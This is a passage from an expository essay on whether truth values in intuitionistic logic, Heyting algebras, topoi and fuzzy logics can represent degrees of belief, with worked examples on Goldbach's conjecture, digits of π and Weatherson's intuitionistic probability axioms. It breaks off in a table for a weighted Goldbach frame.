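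A valuation assigns elements of the algebra to the simplest sentences, and the algebra's operations determine the values of the rest. The value of "A and B" is defined as the meet of the values of A and B, so a valuation preserves meets. Aryal (2024), in *Intuitionistic Logic, Dual Intuitionistic Logic, and Modality*, reports a common complaint that such a semantics is "syntax in disguise", because the algebra's operations copy the connectives so closely. Models made of open sets are an answer to this complaint.

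A *topological space* is a set of points, some of whose subsets are called *open*. The empty set, the whole space, any union of open sets and the overlap of any two open sets must all be open. On the real line, an interval without its endpoints is open. Suppose we can measure an unknown quantity to any finite precision. An open set corresponds to a claim that a good enough measurement would confirm if it were true, such as "the quantity is positive". The negation of an open set is the largest open set that does not overlap it, so the negation of "the quantity is positive" is the set of negative numbers. The value of "positive or not positive" is therefore every number except 0. It leaves out 0 because, if the quantity is exactly 0, no measurement will confirm that it is positive or rule this out.

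The upward-closed sets of a Kripke frame satisfy the conditions for open sets, so frames are a special case of spaces. In the other direction, Marshall Stone proved that every Heyting algebra is part of the algebra of open sets of some space, whose points are the *prime filters* of the Heyting algebra. Roughly, a prime filter is a set of elements that could be everything established at some stage. It contains every element above any of its members and the meet of any two members, and if it contains x ∨ y, it contains x or y. The five-element algebra has three prime filters: the elements that contain a, the elements that contain b, and the whole frame alone. These correspond to the stages a, b and r, so we can recover the frame from the algebra. Stone's theorem is similar to the representation theorem for coherent probabilities, but it uses open sets of points instead of a measure on models.

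In *A Semantic Hierarchy for Intuitionistic Logic*, Bezhanishvili and Holliday rank Kripke frames as the least general of the standard semantics and Heyting algebras as the most general.

### What exact conjunctions cost

Suppose that p and q are two conjectures that could both be true, and add a stage c, reachable from both a and b, where both hold. The value of p is then {a,c}, the value of q is {b,c}, and the value of "p and q" is {c}. The values of p and q determine the value of the conjunction because sets carry more information than numbers. To write these sets down, we have to specify the stages in enough detail to show where p and q overlap.

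A Heyting algebra can have infinitely many truth values. In classical logic, a single sentence p generates only four non-equivalent sentences: p, "not p", a tautology and a contradiction. In intuitionistic logic, it generates infinitely many, including "not not p" and "not not p implies p". Logicians have completely described the infinite algebra these sentences form, but Bumpus and Kocsis note that the algebras for two or more sentences are still poorly understood.

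These values also do not measure strength of belief. One value is below another exactly when the corresponding implication is fully true, and neither {a} nor {b} is below the other. The frame therefore does not show whether a proof or a counterexample is more likely. Checking more even numbers makes mathematicians more confident of Goldbach's conjecture, but the value of p is still {a}. We could add a stage for each number checked, but this would only lengthen the path to a. Defenders of the algebraic approach can reply that confidence is a separate matter, which weights on the stages could represent.

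### Omniscience about intuitionistic logic

A formula is provable in intuitionistic logic exactly when it has the top value under every valuation in every Heyting algebra. An agent described by a frame has therefore already established every intuitionistic theorem at stage r. The forum post *Why Rationalists Shouldn’t be Interested in Topos Theory* gives this as one of its reasons to doubt that such values can represent beliefs.

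Intuitionistic logic has fewer theorems than classical logic, so the agent has to be certain of less. But its theorems are no easier to recognise. Deciding whether a propositional formula is an intuitionistic theorem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe this is harder than recognising classical tautologies.

The frame above treats Goldbach's conjecture as a letter with no inner structure, much as Garber treated his atoms. Requiring the axioms of intuitionistic arithmetic to hold at every stage brings back the original difficulty, because the values then reflect what follows from the axioms, as coherent probabilities do, rather than what anyone has worked out. If the conjecture is false, a finite check proves q, so the value of q is the whole frame. For the same reason, "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" is either fully true or fully false.

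Artemov and Protopopescu describe the stages as "the states of information of an ideal researcher". This researcher never forgets anything and never has to withdraw a proof, so a frame cannot represent a faulty proof that everyone accepted for years.

### No third truth value

The elements {a}, {b} and {a,b} look like truth values between true and false, but one can prove in intuitionistic logic that no truth value is neither true nor false. Bauer (2015) explains in *Intermediate truth values* how the two are compatible.

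A truth value p is *intermediate* if it equals neither "true" nor "false". Inside the logic, "p is not equal to true" is equivalent to "not p", and "p is not equal to false" is equivalent to "not not p". An intermediate p would satisfy both, which is a contradiction. In the example, "not p" has the value {b} and "not not p" has the value {a}, which do not overlap, so "p is intermediate" has the empty value. Excluded middle is the stronger claim that every truth value is either true or false, and it is not provable in intuitionistic logic.

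From outside the model, we can compare {a} with the other four sets and see that it is neither empty nor the whole frame. A mathematician reasoning inside the model can only consider where a sentence holds, and "p is intermediate" holds nowhere. We can therefore use {a} to describe the mathematician's position, but the mathematician cannot assert that p has this value.

The same is true of being undecided. "Goldbach's conjecture is undecided" is true at r but not at a or b. The set where it is true, {r}, is not upward-closed, so no sentence built from p and q with the connectives above can have it as a value. An agent needs a richer language to reason about what it has not yet settled.

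### How many elements obey excluded middle

Bumpus and Kocsis pick an element x of a finite Heyting algebra uniformly at random and calculate the probability that x ∨ ¬x is the top element. In a Boolean algebra this probability is 1. They prove that in every other finite Heyting algebra it is at most 2/3.

Two of the five elements in the example, the empty set and the whole frame, obey excluded middle. For {a}, {b} and {a,b}, the join of the element and its negation is only {a,b}. The probability is therefore 2/5, well below the limit.

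The proof works by splitting the algebra into smaller ones:

1. If only the top and the bottom obey excluded middle, the probability is 2 divided by the number of elements. A two-element algebra is Boolean, so a non-Boolean one has at least three elements and the probability is at most 2/3.
2. If another element c also obeys excluded middle, the algebra is the product of two smaller algebras, the elements above c and the elements below c (each including c itself). Every x corresponds to the pair (x ∨ c, x ∧ c), and every such pair occurs.
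3. An element of a product obeys excluded middle exactly when both its parts do, so the two probabilities multiply. If the whole algebra is not Boolean, at least one of the smaller algebras is not Boolean either. Repeating the argument there gives a factor of at most 2/3.

The example falls under step 1. A three-element algebra, such as that of a frame in which r leads only to a, reaches the limit of 2/3. *Satisfiability degrees for BCK-algebras* (2022) finds the same limit for a different family, the bounded commutative BCK-algebras.

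The law of double negation, ¬¬x = x, can fail for an arbitrarily small fraction of the elements, whereas excluded middle fails for at least a third of them if it fails at all. In the example, double negation holds for four of the five elements and fails only for {a,b}. In general, adding a new top to a Boolean algebra with 2^n elements gives a Heyting algebra in which the law fails for only one of the 2^n + 1 elements.

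Bumpus and Kocsis use this to test whether an algebra is Boolean by checking whether two randomly chosen elements obey excluded middle. If the algebra is not Boolean, both elements obey it with probability at most 4/9, so the test detects a non-Boolean algebra more than half the time. They also suggest, with reservations, that if physical evidence could ever count against the classical laws of propositional logic, there would be plenty of it. But their theorem is about the elements of an algebra, not the sentences that mathematicians care about. A valuation could give almost all of those sentences the top or bottom value even if the algebra has many other elements.

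### Quantifiers and sheaves

To handle "some" and "every", a Kripke model gives each stage a collection of objects, which carry over to later stages. "Some x has property φ" holds at a stage if an object available there has the property. "Every x has property φ" holds at a stage if all objects available there have the property, and the same is true at every stage reachable from it.

A well-known classical proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2^√2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is another example. Let a be a stage where someone has proved that √2^√2 is rational, and b one where someone has proved that it is irrational. The proof provides an example at a and a different one at b, but none at r, so on this proof alone the existence claim has the value {a,b}. The proof depends on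 "√2^√2 is rational or it is not", which has the same value. (Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that √2^√2 is irrational, so inquiry in fact led to b.)

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kripke models* treats these models as a special case of models in a *topos*, a mathematical universe whose logic is in general intuitionistic. For example, the *sheaves* on a topological space form a topos. A sheaf specifies which objects exist over each open set and how to restrict them to smaller open sets. If objects over several open sets agree wherever those sets overlap, they combine into exactly one object over the union. Continuous functions form a sheaf, and the truth value of "f equals g" is the largest open set on which the two functions agree.

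As Bauer notes, the truth values of this topos are the open sets of the space. Mathematicians can reason in the topos about numbers, functions and sets, as long as their arguments are constructive. Paßmann (2018) studies models of entire set theories based on Heyting algebras and Kripke frames, using structures that Fourman and Scott introduced in the 1970s.

The value of "some x has property φ" is the union of the values of its instances. The value of "every x has property φ" is the largest open set contained in the intersection of those values. In the measurement example, let the nth instance be "the quantity is less than 1/n away from 0". The instances all hold only at 0, and {0} contains no open set except the empty one, so the general claim has the empty value. If the quantity is 0, measurements can confirm each instance, but none can confirm that the quantity is exactly 0. Under the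 Gaifman condition, by contrast, the probabilities of conjunctions of instances determine the probability of the general claim.

### Adding an operator for belief

Most mathematicians believe Fermat's Last Theorem but could not produce a proof of it. To represent such beliefs, Artemov and Protopopescu add an operator K to intuitionistic logic, where KA means that someone has verified A by adequate means, not necessarily by finding a proof. Their logic of belief has two axioms for K:

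- A → KA, because a proof is the strictest kind of verification.
- K(A → B) → (KA → KB), so beliefs follow implications.

For knowledge, they add KA → ¬¬A, which means a known sentence cannot be false. They reject KA → A because expert testimony, or a computer check with a tiny chance of error, can verify a sentence without supplying a proof.

In their models, each stage u has an *audit set* E(u) of stages reachable from u at which a verification could take place. KA holds at u if A holds at every stage in E(u). Moving to a later stage can shrink the audit set but never enlarge it. For knowledge, the set must not be empty.

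In the Goldbach frame, let the audit sets be E(a) = {a}, E(b) = {b} and E(r) = {a,b}. Then Kp has the value {a}, K(not p) has the value {b}, and K(p or not p) is fully true. At r, the agent knows that the conjecture is true or false without knowing which. Artemov and Protopopescu use a model of this shape to show that knowing a disjunction does not require knowing either of its parts.

By contrast, K(A and B) is equivalent to "KA and KB" for any choice of audit sets, because E(u) lies inside the overlap of two values exactly when it lies inside both. This conjunction closure seems right for beliefs based on proof, but less so for beliefs based on computer checks, because small chances of error add up over many sentences.

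The agent also believes every theorem of the logic, by the first axiom. *An analytic calculus for intuitionistic belief* (Perini Brogi, 2021) proves that the logic of belief is decidable, so a program can in principle list the agent's certainties up to any given length. *Curry-Howard-Lambek correspondence for intuitionistic belief* (Perini Brogi, 2020) corrects an interpretation of K that Artemov and Protopopescu had suggested, which reads KA as the bare information that A has a proof. Under that reading, KKA would be equivalent to KA, but KKA can hold without KA. For example, suppose r leads to s and s leads to t, p holds only at t, E(r) is {s,t}, and E(s) and E(t) are both {t}. Then KKp holds at r but Kp does not.

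An agent cannot use the operator to express ignorance. In the logic of knowledge, "not KA" is equivalent to "not A". If A implies KA, then "not KA" implies "not A", and the axiom KA → ¬¬A gives the converse. "I know neither p nor not p" is therefore a contradiction, even though it accurately describes the agent at r.

The logic of belief allows false beliefs but gives the agent no way to abandon them. Suppose E(r) = {a}, so that at r the agent believes Goldbach's conjecture. Artemov and Protopopescu use a similar model for Europeans who believed that all swans were white before they reached Australia. If someone then finds a counterexample to the conjecture, inquiry moves to b. The audit set at b must lie inside both {a}, the audit set at r, and {b}, because only b is reachable from b. It is therefore empty, and the agent believes every sentence, including contradictions. Mathematicians,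 by contrast, stopped believing that 2^67 − 1 was prime when they learned that it is composite.

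## Why a single number per sentence cannot act as a truth value

Using probabilities as truth values would be an obvious way to combine the exact "and" of a Heyting algebra with a measure of confidence, and people have tried this since the beginnings of many-valued logic. *Philosophical lessons of entanglement* (2011) reports that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz equated truth values between 0 and 1 with probabilities in an early paper. Hans Reichenbach also treated probability as a truth value, but he took probabilities to be frequencies, so his truth values belonged to sequences of sentences rather than to single sentences.

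### The minimum and the product

*Why Rationalists Shouldn't be Interested in Topos Theory* concludes that no topos has truth values that behave like an agent's degrees of belief. The truth values of such a topos would have to be the numbers from 0 to 1 in their usual order. In a topos, the value of "A and B" is the meet of the two values, which for numbers is the smaller one. But the post takes the probability of "A and B" to be the product of the two probabilities. If A and B both have the value 0.5, their meet is 0.5 and their product is 0.25.

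The conclusion is right, but the argument needs a correction, because probabilities multiply only if the sentences are probabilistically independent. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, and let A be "the digit is odd". In the table, A and every choice of B have probability 0.5.

| B | Digits for which both hold | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| the digit is even | none | 0 |
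| the digit is at most 4 | 1, 3 | 0.2 |
| the digit is at least 5 | 5, 7, 9 | 0.3 |
| the digit is odd | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.5 |

If B is instead "the next digit is odd" and the agent treats the two digits as independent, the conjunction has probability 0.25. A function that computes the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its two parts would have to return all five answers for the same input, 0.5 and 0.5. No function can do this, so the minimum, the product and every other function of two numbers fail.

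There is one way around this argument. Suppose an agent gives the four combinations of two sentences these weights:

| Case | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1/15 |
| A only | 2/15 |
| B only | 4/15 |
| neither | 8/15 |

The sixteen possible sets of cases now have sixteen different probabilities, from 0/15 to 15/15, so each probability identifies a set. This agent can therefore calculate the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its two parts, by writing the two numerators in binary and keeping only the 1s they share. A has probability 3/15 and B has 5/15. In binary, 3 is 0011 and 5 is 0101, which both have a 1 only in the last digit, so "A and B" has probability 1/15.

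But the rule uses the numbers only as labels for sets and ignores how large the numbers are. Two sentences with probability 3/15 have a conjunction with probability 3/15, but if one of them had probability 4/15 instead, the conjunction would have probability 0. The rule also depends on these particular weights. If the agent comes to think all four cases equally likely, A, B and their negations all have probability 1/2, and no rule can calculate the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its parts.

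### Truth values on a line

The same problem affects any truth values, numeric or not, that form a *total order*, in which any two values can be ranked. The meet of two such values is the lower one, and the join is the higher one.

Suppose a valuation v of classical sentences in a total order preserves "and", "or" and "not". The value of "not A" must then be a complement of the value of A, so their join is the top value and their meet is the bottom value. It follows that every sentence has the top value or the bottom value:

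1. The join of v(A) and v(not A) is the top. In a total order the join is one of the two values, so either v(A) or v(not A) is the top.
2. If v(A) is the top, A is fully true.
3. If v(not A) is the top, the meet of v(A) and v(not A) is v(A) itself, because nothing is above the top. This meet must be the bottom, so A is fully false.

A valuation with values between true and false must therefore give up the total order, classical logic or the preservation of some connective. The valuation into sets of low, middle and high digits gives up the total order. A coherent probability assignment keeps the order and the logic but doesn't preserve "and" or "or".

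The topos post has an example that gives up classical logic, and there a single number per sentence is enough. In the topos of infinite sequences of sets, a sentence's truth value amounts to the position in the sequence from which it holds. We can read the positions as dates. If someone proves A on day 3 and B on day 5, then "A and B" is established from day 5 and "A or B" from day 3. One number per sentence is enough because the dates of two proofs determine the date by which both exist.

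Probabilities do not behave like the values in a totally ordered Heyting algebra, where one of "A implies B" and "B implies A" always has the top value. If Goldbach's conjecture had the value 0.98 and the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) had the value 0.99, it would be fully true that the first implies the second. Negations also get the wrong values. If "the digit is a 7" has the value 0.1, "the digit is not a 7" gets 0 instead of 0.9, because 0 is the only value whose meet with 0.1 is 0.

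### Theorems with value 1

The post's other argument starts from the fact that provable sentences always have the top truth value, which here would be 1. The post assumes its readers accept the slogan that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, which would mean that nothing should be provable and the logic would be useless.

This argument does not distinguish truth values from probabilities. Classical tautologies have probability 1, as Williams (2013) notes in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, and coherent assignments also give probability 1 to every theorem of the axioms. One commenter adds that the probability of X given X is 1, so any model of probability must include 1. The slogan is a warning about evidence. Conditioning can never lower a probability of 1, and an agent should rarely be that sure of an empirical claim.

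The argument has some force as an objection to logical omniscience, but that objection applies at least as strongly to coherent probabilities, which must also give 1 to every instance of excluded middle.

### Fuzzy conjunctions and what they assume

*Fuzzy logic* uses truth values between 0 and 1 to represent vagueness, and computes the value of every compound sentence from the values of its parts. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni, in *Reasoning about uncertainty of fuzzy events*, list three main rules for "and": the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction max(0, x + y − 1). If we apply these rules to probabilities, each makes a fixed assumption about how the sentences overlap. The minimum assumes the greatest possible overlap, so that the less probable sentence implies the other. The product assumes independence. The Łukasiewicz conjunction assumes the least possible overlap, so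 it gives the lower conjunction bound.

| Rule | "odd and odd" | "odd and even" | "odd and at least 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coherent probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each assumption is reasonable for some pairs of sentences, but none can hold for all. Suppose A, B and C all have probability 0.5 and every pair has the least possible overlap. Then, apart from cases with probability 0, B holds exactly when A does not, and C holds exactly when B does not. So C holds when A does, and "A and C" has probability 0.5 instead of the 0 that least overlap requires. Independence cannot hold for every pair either, because no sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is independent of itself.

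The minimum works better for sentences without negation. Take the vague sentences "1,000 is a large number" and "2,000 is a large number", with values 0.6 and 0.7. We can read these values as the chances that a randomly chosen standard of largeness would count each number as large. Any standard that counts 1,000 as large also counts 2,000 as large, so the chance that both count as large is 0.6, the minimum. The same holds for any number of sentences of this form joined by "and" and "or". But if "n is large" has value 0.5, the minimum gives 0.5 to "n is large and n is not large", although no standard makes that sentence true.

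Jonathan Lawry studies this connection using probability distributions over truth models. When every sentence in a model is either true or false, he can recover the minimum and maximum rules only for a fragment of the language. With Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a sentence may also be borderline, he fully characterises the truth degrees that follow these rules. A contradiction can then have an intermediate value, because "A and not A" is borderline rather than false whenever A is borderline.

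That is not acceptable for an unknown digit of π, because the digit is not both odd and even before we compute it, and more computation will reveal which it is. The same treatment may be acceptable for vague sentences such as "1,000 is large", which no computation can settle, but the rules of fuzzy logic are disputed even for these. If a shade on the border between red and orange is red to degree 0.5 and orange to degree 0.5, many people would call "it is red and it is orange" false. But "it is red and it is red" also joins two sentences of degree 0.5, and it is no less true than "it is red". *Philosophical lessons of entanglement* notes that some authors therefore want degrees of truth to behave like probabilities.

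### Sentences about their own truth

Self-reference is a better reason to accept fuzzy truth values within mathematics. The sentence "this sentence is false" can be neither true nor false. But if "not" turns the value x into 1 − x, the sentence can consistently have the value 1/2, which solves x = 1 − x. In general, if a sentence's value depends continuously on itself, a consistent value exists. This follows from the same fixed-point theorem used to set the prices in logical induction.

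This works only if the language does not contain a sharp notion of full truth. Flaminio and colleagues describe a connective Δ for which ΔA has value 1 if A has value 1, and 0 otherwise. With Δ and self-reference we can form "this sentence is not fully true". If its value is 1, it should be 0, and if its value is less than 1, it should be 1. Because Δ is discontinuous at 1, the fixed-point theorem does not apply, and the paradox returns.

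The probability that a digit is odd measures uncertainty about an unknown fact, whereas a value of 1/2 for the liar sentence does not. An agent might need both kinds of value, but the success of fuzzy values with paradoxes doesn't make them a measure of confidence in Goldbach's conjecture.

### Multiplication as a second conjunction

The topos post ends by suggesting *linear logic*, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, as a better basis for probability. Linear logic treats premises as resources that an argument uses up, and it has two kinds of "and". The first offers a choice between A and B, as when a customer with one coin can buy either tea or coffee from a vending machine. The second supplies both A and B, so the customer would need two coins.

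A logic can then have both the minimum and the product, so the two no longer conflict. A commenter on the post points out that the numbers from 0 to 1 form a *quantale* under multiplication. A quantale is an ordered collection in which every set of elements has a join, with an associative multiplication that distributes over joins. The commenter claims that extending this multiplication to the sheaves on the interval gives a topos whose truth values are probabilities, but names a technique without giving a proof.

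Even if the claim is correct, multiplication still depends only on two numbers. If "odd" has the value 0.5, multiplication gives "odd and odd" the value 0.25, which is the right probability that two independent digits are both odd. But if both statements are about the same digit, the value should stay at 0.5, because a mathematical fact can be reused, and learning it twice tells us no more than learning it once.

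The second conjunction, multiplication, has the advantage of connecting implication with conditional probability. If we replace the meet by multiplication in the definition of implication for Heyting algebras, the value of "x implies y" becomes the greatest z with z × x ≤ y. This is y/x if x > y, and 1 otherwise. Let x be the probability that the digit is odd, 0.5, and y the probability that it is odd and at least 5, 0.3. Then y/x = 0.6, the conditional probability that the digit is at least 5 given that it is odd. But this calculation needs the probability of the conjunction, 0.3, as an input, and the quantale gives no way to derive it from the probabilities that the digit is odd and that it is at least 5, which are both 0.5.

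### Döring and Isham's translation

In *Classical and Quantum Probabilities as Truth Values* (2011), Döring and Isham did construct a topos with exactly one truth value for each probability. They were addressing a problem with their earlier truth values for quantum theory, which recorded, roughly, which propositions are certain in a given state. Two states with weights 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 3/4, 1/4, 0 on the same three alternatives make the same propositions certain, so those truth values did not distinguish them.

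Their solution is to ask about every threshold at once. For ordinary probability it goes as follows:

1. Take the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and count as open only the intervals (0, r) for r from 0 to 1, where (0, 0) is the empty set. The overlap of two such intervals and the union of any collection of them are again intervals of this form.
2. Form the topos of sheaves on this space. Its truth values correspond to the open sets, and so to the numbers from 0 to 1.
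3. Give a proposition with probability p the truth value that corresponds to (0, p). At each threshold r, this truth value records whether the probability is at least r, and if not, how far below r it falls.

We can recover the probability from the truth value. *Lectures on Topos Quantum Theory* (2012) concludes that truth values can replace probabilities without losing information. This is correct for individual probabilities, but it does not follow that the logic of the topos governs how probabilities combine.

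In the digit example, "odd" and "at least 5" both get the truth value (0, 0.5). The meet of this interval with itself is (0, 0.5), but "odd and at least 5" has probability 0.3 and gets (0, 0.3). The translation therefore does not preserve meets. It does not preserve joins either, because "odd" and "even" both get (0, 0.5), while "odd or even" gets (0, 1).

The translation fails at its first step, from propositions to numbers, because that step is an ordinary probability measure. Döring and Isham say that the measure is not a Heyting algebra morphism, meaning that it does not preserve all the operations of the algebra. The second step, from numbers to truth values, does preserve order, meets and joins. Döring and Isham treat the fact that the numbers from 0 to 1 form a Heyting algebra as a coincidence and say that the role of this structure is "not entirely clear at the moment".

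They do prove that their translation preserves the joins of increasing sequences of propositions. This means that if each proposition implies the next, the truth value of "at least one of them holds" is the join of their truth values. They call this the logical reformulation of countable additivity, but it is weaker than additivity. If we squared every probability, the rule for increasing sequences would still hold, but "odd" and "even" would each get 0.25 while "odd or even" would get 1. The additivity that probabilities need has to come from the measure, which is outside the logic.

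Döring and Isham wanted an account of probability that would make sense for the universe as a whole, which has no outside observer and cannot be the subject of repeated experiments. They suggest reading their truth values as propensities, or objective tendencies, and were not trying to describe a reasoner's beliefs. Their construction does not preserve meets. This is no objection to their aim, but it means we cannot use the construction to obtain the probability of a conjunction by logic alone.

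### "Probably" as an operator

Flaminio and colleagues distinguish degrees of belief from degrees of truth. In their account, the degree of belief in A can be the degree to which "A is probable" is true, but not the degree to which A itself is true. If the degree of belief that the digit is odd is 0.5, then "the digit is probably odd" is true to degree 0.5, while "the digit is odd" is still either true or false. Petr Hájek and Dagmar Harmancová first proposed this reading.

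Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025) build on it in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*. Their operator Pr applies to a sentence of classical logic, and the value of Pr(A) is the probability of the event that A describes. Fuzzy connectives then combine these values. The language has two ways to put "and" into a claim about probability:

- Pr(A and B) takes the overlap of the two events first and then measures it. For "odd" and "at least 5" the value is 0.3.
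- "Pr(A) and Pr(B)" measures the events first and then combines the numbers. The value is 0.5 with the minimum and 0 with the Łukasiewicz conjunction.

No contradiction arises, because these are different formulas. The conjunction bounds become laws that relate them. The Łukasiewicz conjunction of Pr(A) and Pr(B) always implies Pr(A and B), which in turn always implies their minimum. (In Łukasiewicz logic "x implies y" has the value min(1, 1 − x + y), so an implication is fully true exactly when y is at least x.)

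The logic can also express the addition law:

Pr(A or B) has the same value as "(Pr(A) implies Pr(A and B)) implies Pr(B)".

For "odd" and "at least 5", the inner implication has the value 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the outer one has the value 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. This is correct, since seven of the ten digits are odd or at least 5. The fuzzy connectives give the right value because Pr(A and B), here 0.3, is already one of the inputs.

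The operator lets us state the laws of probability inside a logic, but the agent must still work out how events overlap. The agent also remains logically omniscient, because every classical tautology inside Pr gets the value 1. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár show that deciding entailment in their full language is PSPACE-complete when each state has only finitely many successors. Deciding entailment in intuitionistic propositional logic is also PSPACE-complete. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo's older approach uses ordinary true-or-false statements about linear inequalities between probabilities. Translations that preserve entailment connect it with the many-valued approach, so the choice between them is partly one of notation.

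The many-valued language is also useful when an agent is unsure which probabilities to adopt. In an example from Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, a robot fetching an item from a warehouse picks the right one with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. An agent who doesn't know whether the light is on can avoid assigning a probability to it by using a second operator, which takes the lowest value over the states the agent can't rule out. Applied to "probably the right item", this operator gives 0.2, which is called a lower probability. The corresponding operator for the highest value gives 0.8.

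*Infra-Bayesian logic*, which grew out of work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses sets of probability distributions as truth values. In simplified form, each value is a convex set of distributions, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The value of "the digit is odd" is the set of distributions that give it probability 1, and "and" is the intersection of two sets. A distribution that gives probability 1 to both "odd" and "at least 5" puts all its weight on 5, 7 and 9, so the intersection is exactly the value of "the digit is odd and at least 5".

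The disjunction ("or") of two convex sets is the smallest convex set that contains both, because their union need not be convex. This breaks the distributive law of classical and intuitionistic logic. Let X, Y and Z be the claims that the probability of "odd" is exactly 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. "Y or Z" covers every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, so "X and (Y or Z)" is the same as X. But "X and Y" and "X and Z" are both empty, so "(X and Y) or (X and Z)" is empty too. Convex sets therefore do not form a Heyting algebra, although they give "and" an exact value.

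## Probability measures on Heyting and Boolean algebras

Döring and Isham started from a probability and looked for a truth value to match it. The opposite order gives better results. A valuation v first assigns each sentence an element of an algebra, and a measure m then assigns each element a number. The probability of a sentence is the measure of its value, P(A) = m(v(A)).

No function can calculate P(A and B) from P(A) and P(B) in general. A two-step valuation does not need one, because it takes the meet before it measures anything:

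P(A and B) = m(v(A) ∧ v(B)).

In the earlier frame for two conjectures p and q that could both be true, p has the value {a,c} and q has the value {b,c}. If the present stage r has weight 0.4 and the stages a, b and c each have weight 0.2, then p and q each have probability 0.4. Their conjunction has the value {c} and probability 0.2, whereas "p and p" has the value {a,c} and probability 0.4. Both conjunctions combine two sentences of probability 0.4, but their probabilities differ because they have different values in the algebra. Assigning algebraic values to sentences preserves meets exactly, while assigning probabilities to those values only has to respect the conjunction bounds.

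### Measure algebras

When the algebra is Boolean and the valuation gives equivalent sentences the same element, this procedure yields exactly the coherent probabilities. A coherent assignment gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, so we can map each sentence to the class of sentences equivalent to it and then measure the class. These classes form the *Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra*. For every coherent assignment, therefore, the first step determines the class of "A and B" from the classes of A and B.

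Quantifiers require more of the algebra, because the value of "some x has property φ" should be the join of the values of its instances, and there may be uncountably many of them. Scott and Krauss dealt with this by generalising structures. In an ordinary structure, a relation such as x < y is either true or false of two objects, whereas in a *probability system* it has a value in a *measure algebra*. This is a Boolean algebra in which every collection of elements has a join, with a countably additive probability measure that is 0 only for the bottom element.

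The standard example consists of the subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 that have a well-defined length, where two sets count as the same element if they differ only by a set of length 0. Every collection of elements has a join for the following reasons:

1. At most n non-overlapping elements can have measure 1/n or more. Any collection of non-overlapping elements above the bottom is therefore countable.
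2. It follows that any collection of elements has the same upper bounds as some countable part of it.
3. Countable joins exist, because the union of countably many measurable sets is measurable.

The measure of the join is then the limit of the measures of finite joins, so the probability of "some x has property φ" satisfies the Gaifman condition, with the system's objects in place of the numbers.

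Krajíček's *Forcing with Random Variables and Proof Complexity* applies a similar construction to weak theories of arithmetic. His truth values are sets of samples rather than probabilities. If X and Y are the results of two dice, the value of "X = Y" is the set of the six doubles, which has probability 1/6, and "X = Y or X ≠ Y" has the top value. The objects in his models are random variables computed by algorithms from a restricted class. If a theory's axioms all have the top value in such a model but some sentence does not, the theory cannot prove that sentence. He uses such models to give a new proof that, in certain restricted proof systems, proofs of the pigeonhole principle must be exponentially long. The principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

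Decades later, Scott returned to measure algebras in a 2012 talk to the Penn Mathematics Colloquium, where he used one to interpret the modal logic S4, a logic of necessity. Lando developed this semantics in a dissertation. In *Boolean-Valued Semantics for the Stochastic λ-Calculus*, Bacci, Furber and colleagues use a measure algebra to reason about programs that make random choices.

### Weatherson's axioms

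To measure a Heyting algebra, we need axioms for probability that do not assume excluded middle. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, gives four axioms that refer to a logic without fixing which one:

1. If A entails every sentence, P(A) = 0.
2. If A is a theorem, P(A) = 1.
3. If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Weatherson's conditions are equivalent to the usual probability axioms under classical entailment, and they define *intuitionistic probability* under intuitionistic entailment. Other logics are possible, although Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, argues that for one logic of vagueness the betting arguments favour different definitions. Conradie, Frittella and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras*, restate the conditions for the elements of a Heyting algebra. They report no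 consensus on what an intuitionistic probability should be, but take Weatherson's conditions to be necessary.

The conjunction bounds survive, although the earlier proof of them does not. That proof split P(A) into P(A and B) and P(A and not B), which is legitimate only if B obeys excluded middle. The new proof is shorter. "A and B" entails A and entails B, so by axiom 3 its probability is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). By axiom 4,

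P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B),

and P(A or B) is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.

For a sentence and its negation, "A and not A" has probability 0, and axiom 4 becomes

P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A).

The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to the probability of "A or not A", which is 1 in classical logic. In intuitionistic logic, "A or not A" is not in general a theorem, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 1.

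Textbooks often state the third and fourth axioms in weaker forms, which require only that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities and that probabilities add over incompatible sentences. This makes no difference in classical logic, but Weatherson shows that it allows strange functions in intuitionistic logic. One of them gives 1 to every sentence that "p or q" entails and 0 to the rest, where p and q are unrelated. Then p and q both have probability 0 and "p or q" has probability 1. This violates the original fourth axiom, even though the function adds correctly over every pair of incompatible sentences.

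Charles Morgan and Hugues Leblanc had earlier proposed a different calculus. Their probability of A given B is the most one would pay for a bet that an unknown set of sentences, stored in a machine, entails A when combined with B. Adding premises never invalidates a proof, so P(A given B and C) is never lower than P(A given B). Weatherson objects that no theory of evidence can accept this, because learning C should lower the probability of A to 0 when C is "not A". Weatherson defines conditional probability as the usual ratio P(A and B)/P(B), which gives 0 in that case.

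### The weighted Goldbach frame

Suppose that, in the three-stage frame for Goldbach's conjecture p, the present stage r has weight 0.5, stage a (a proof) 0.3 and stage b (a counterexample) 0.2.

| Sentence | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | {a} | 0.3 |
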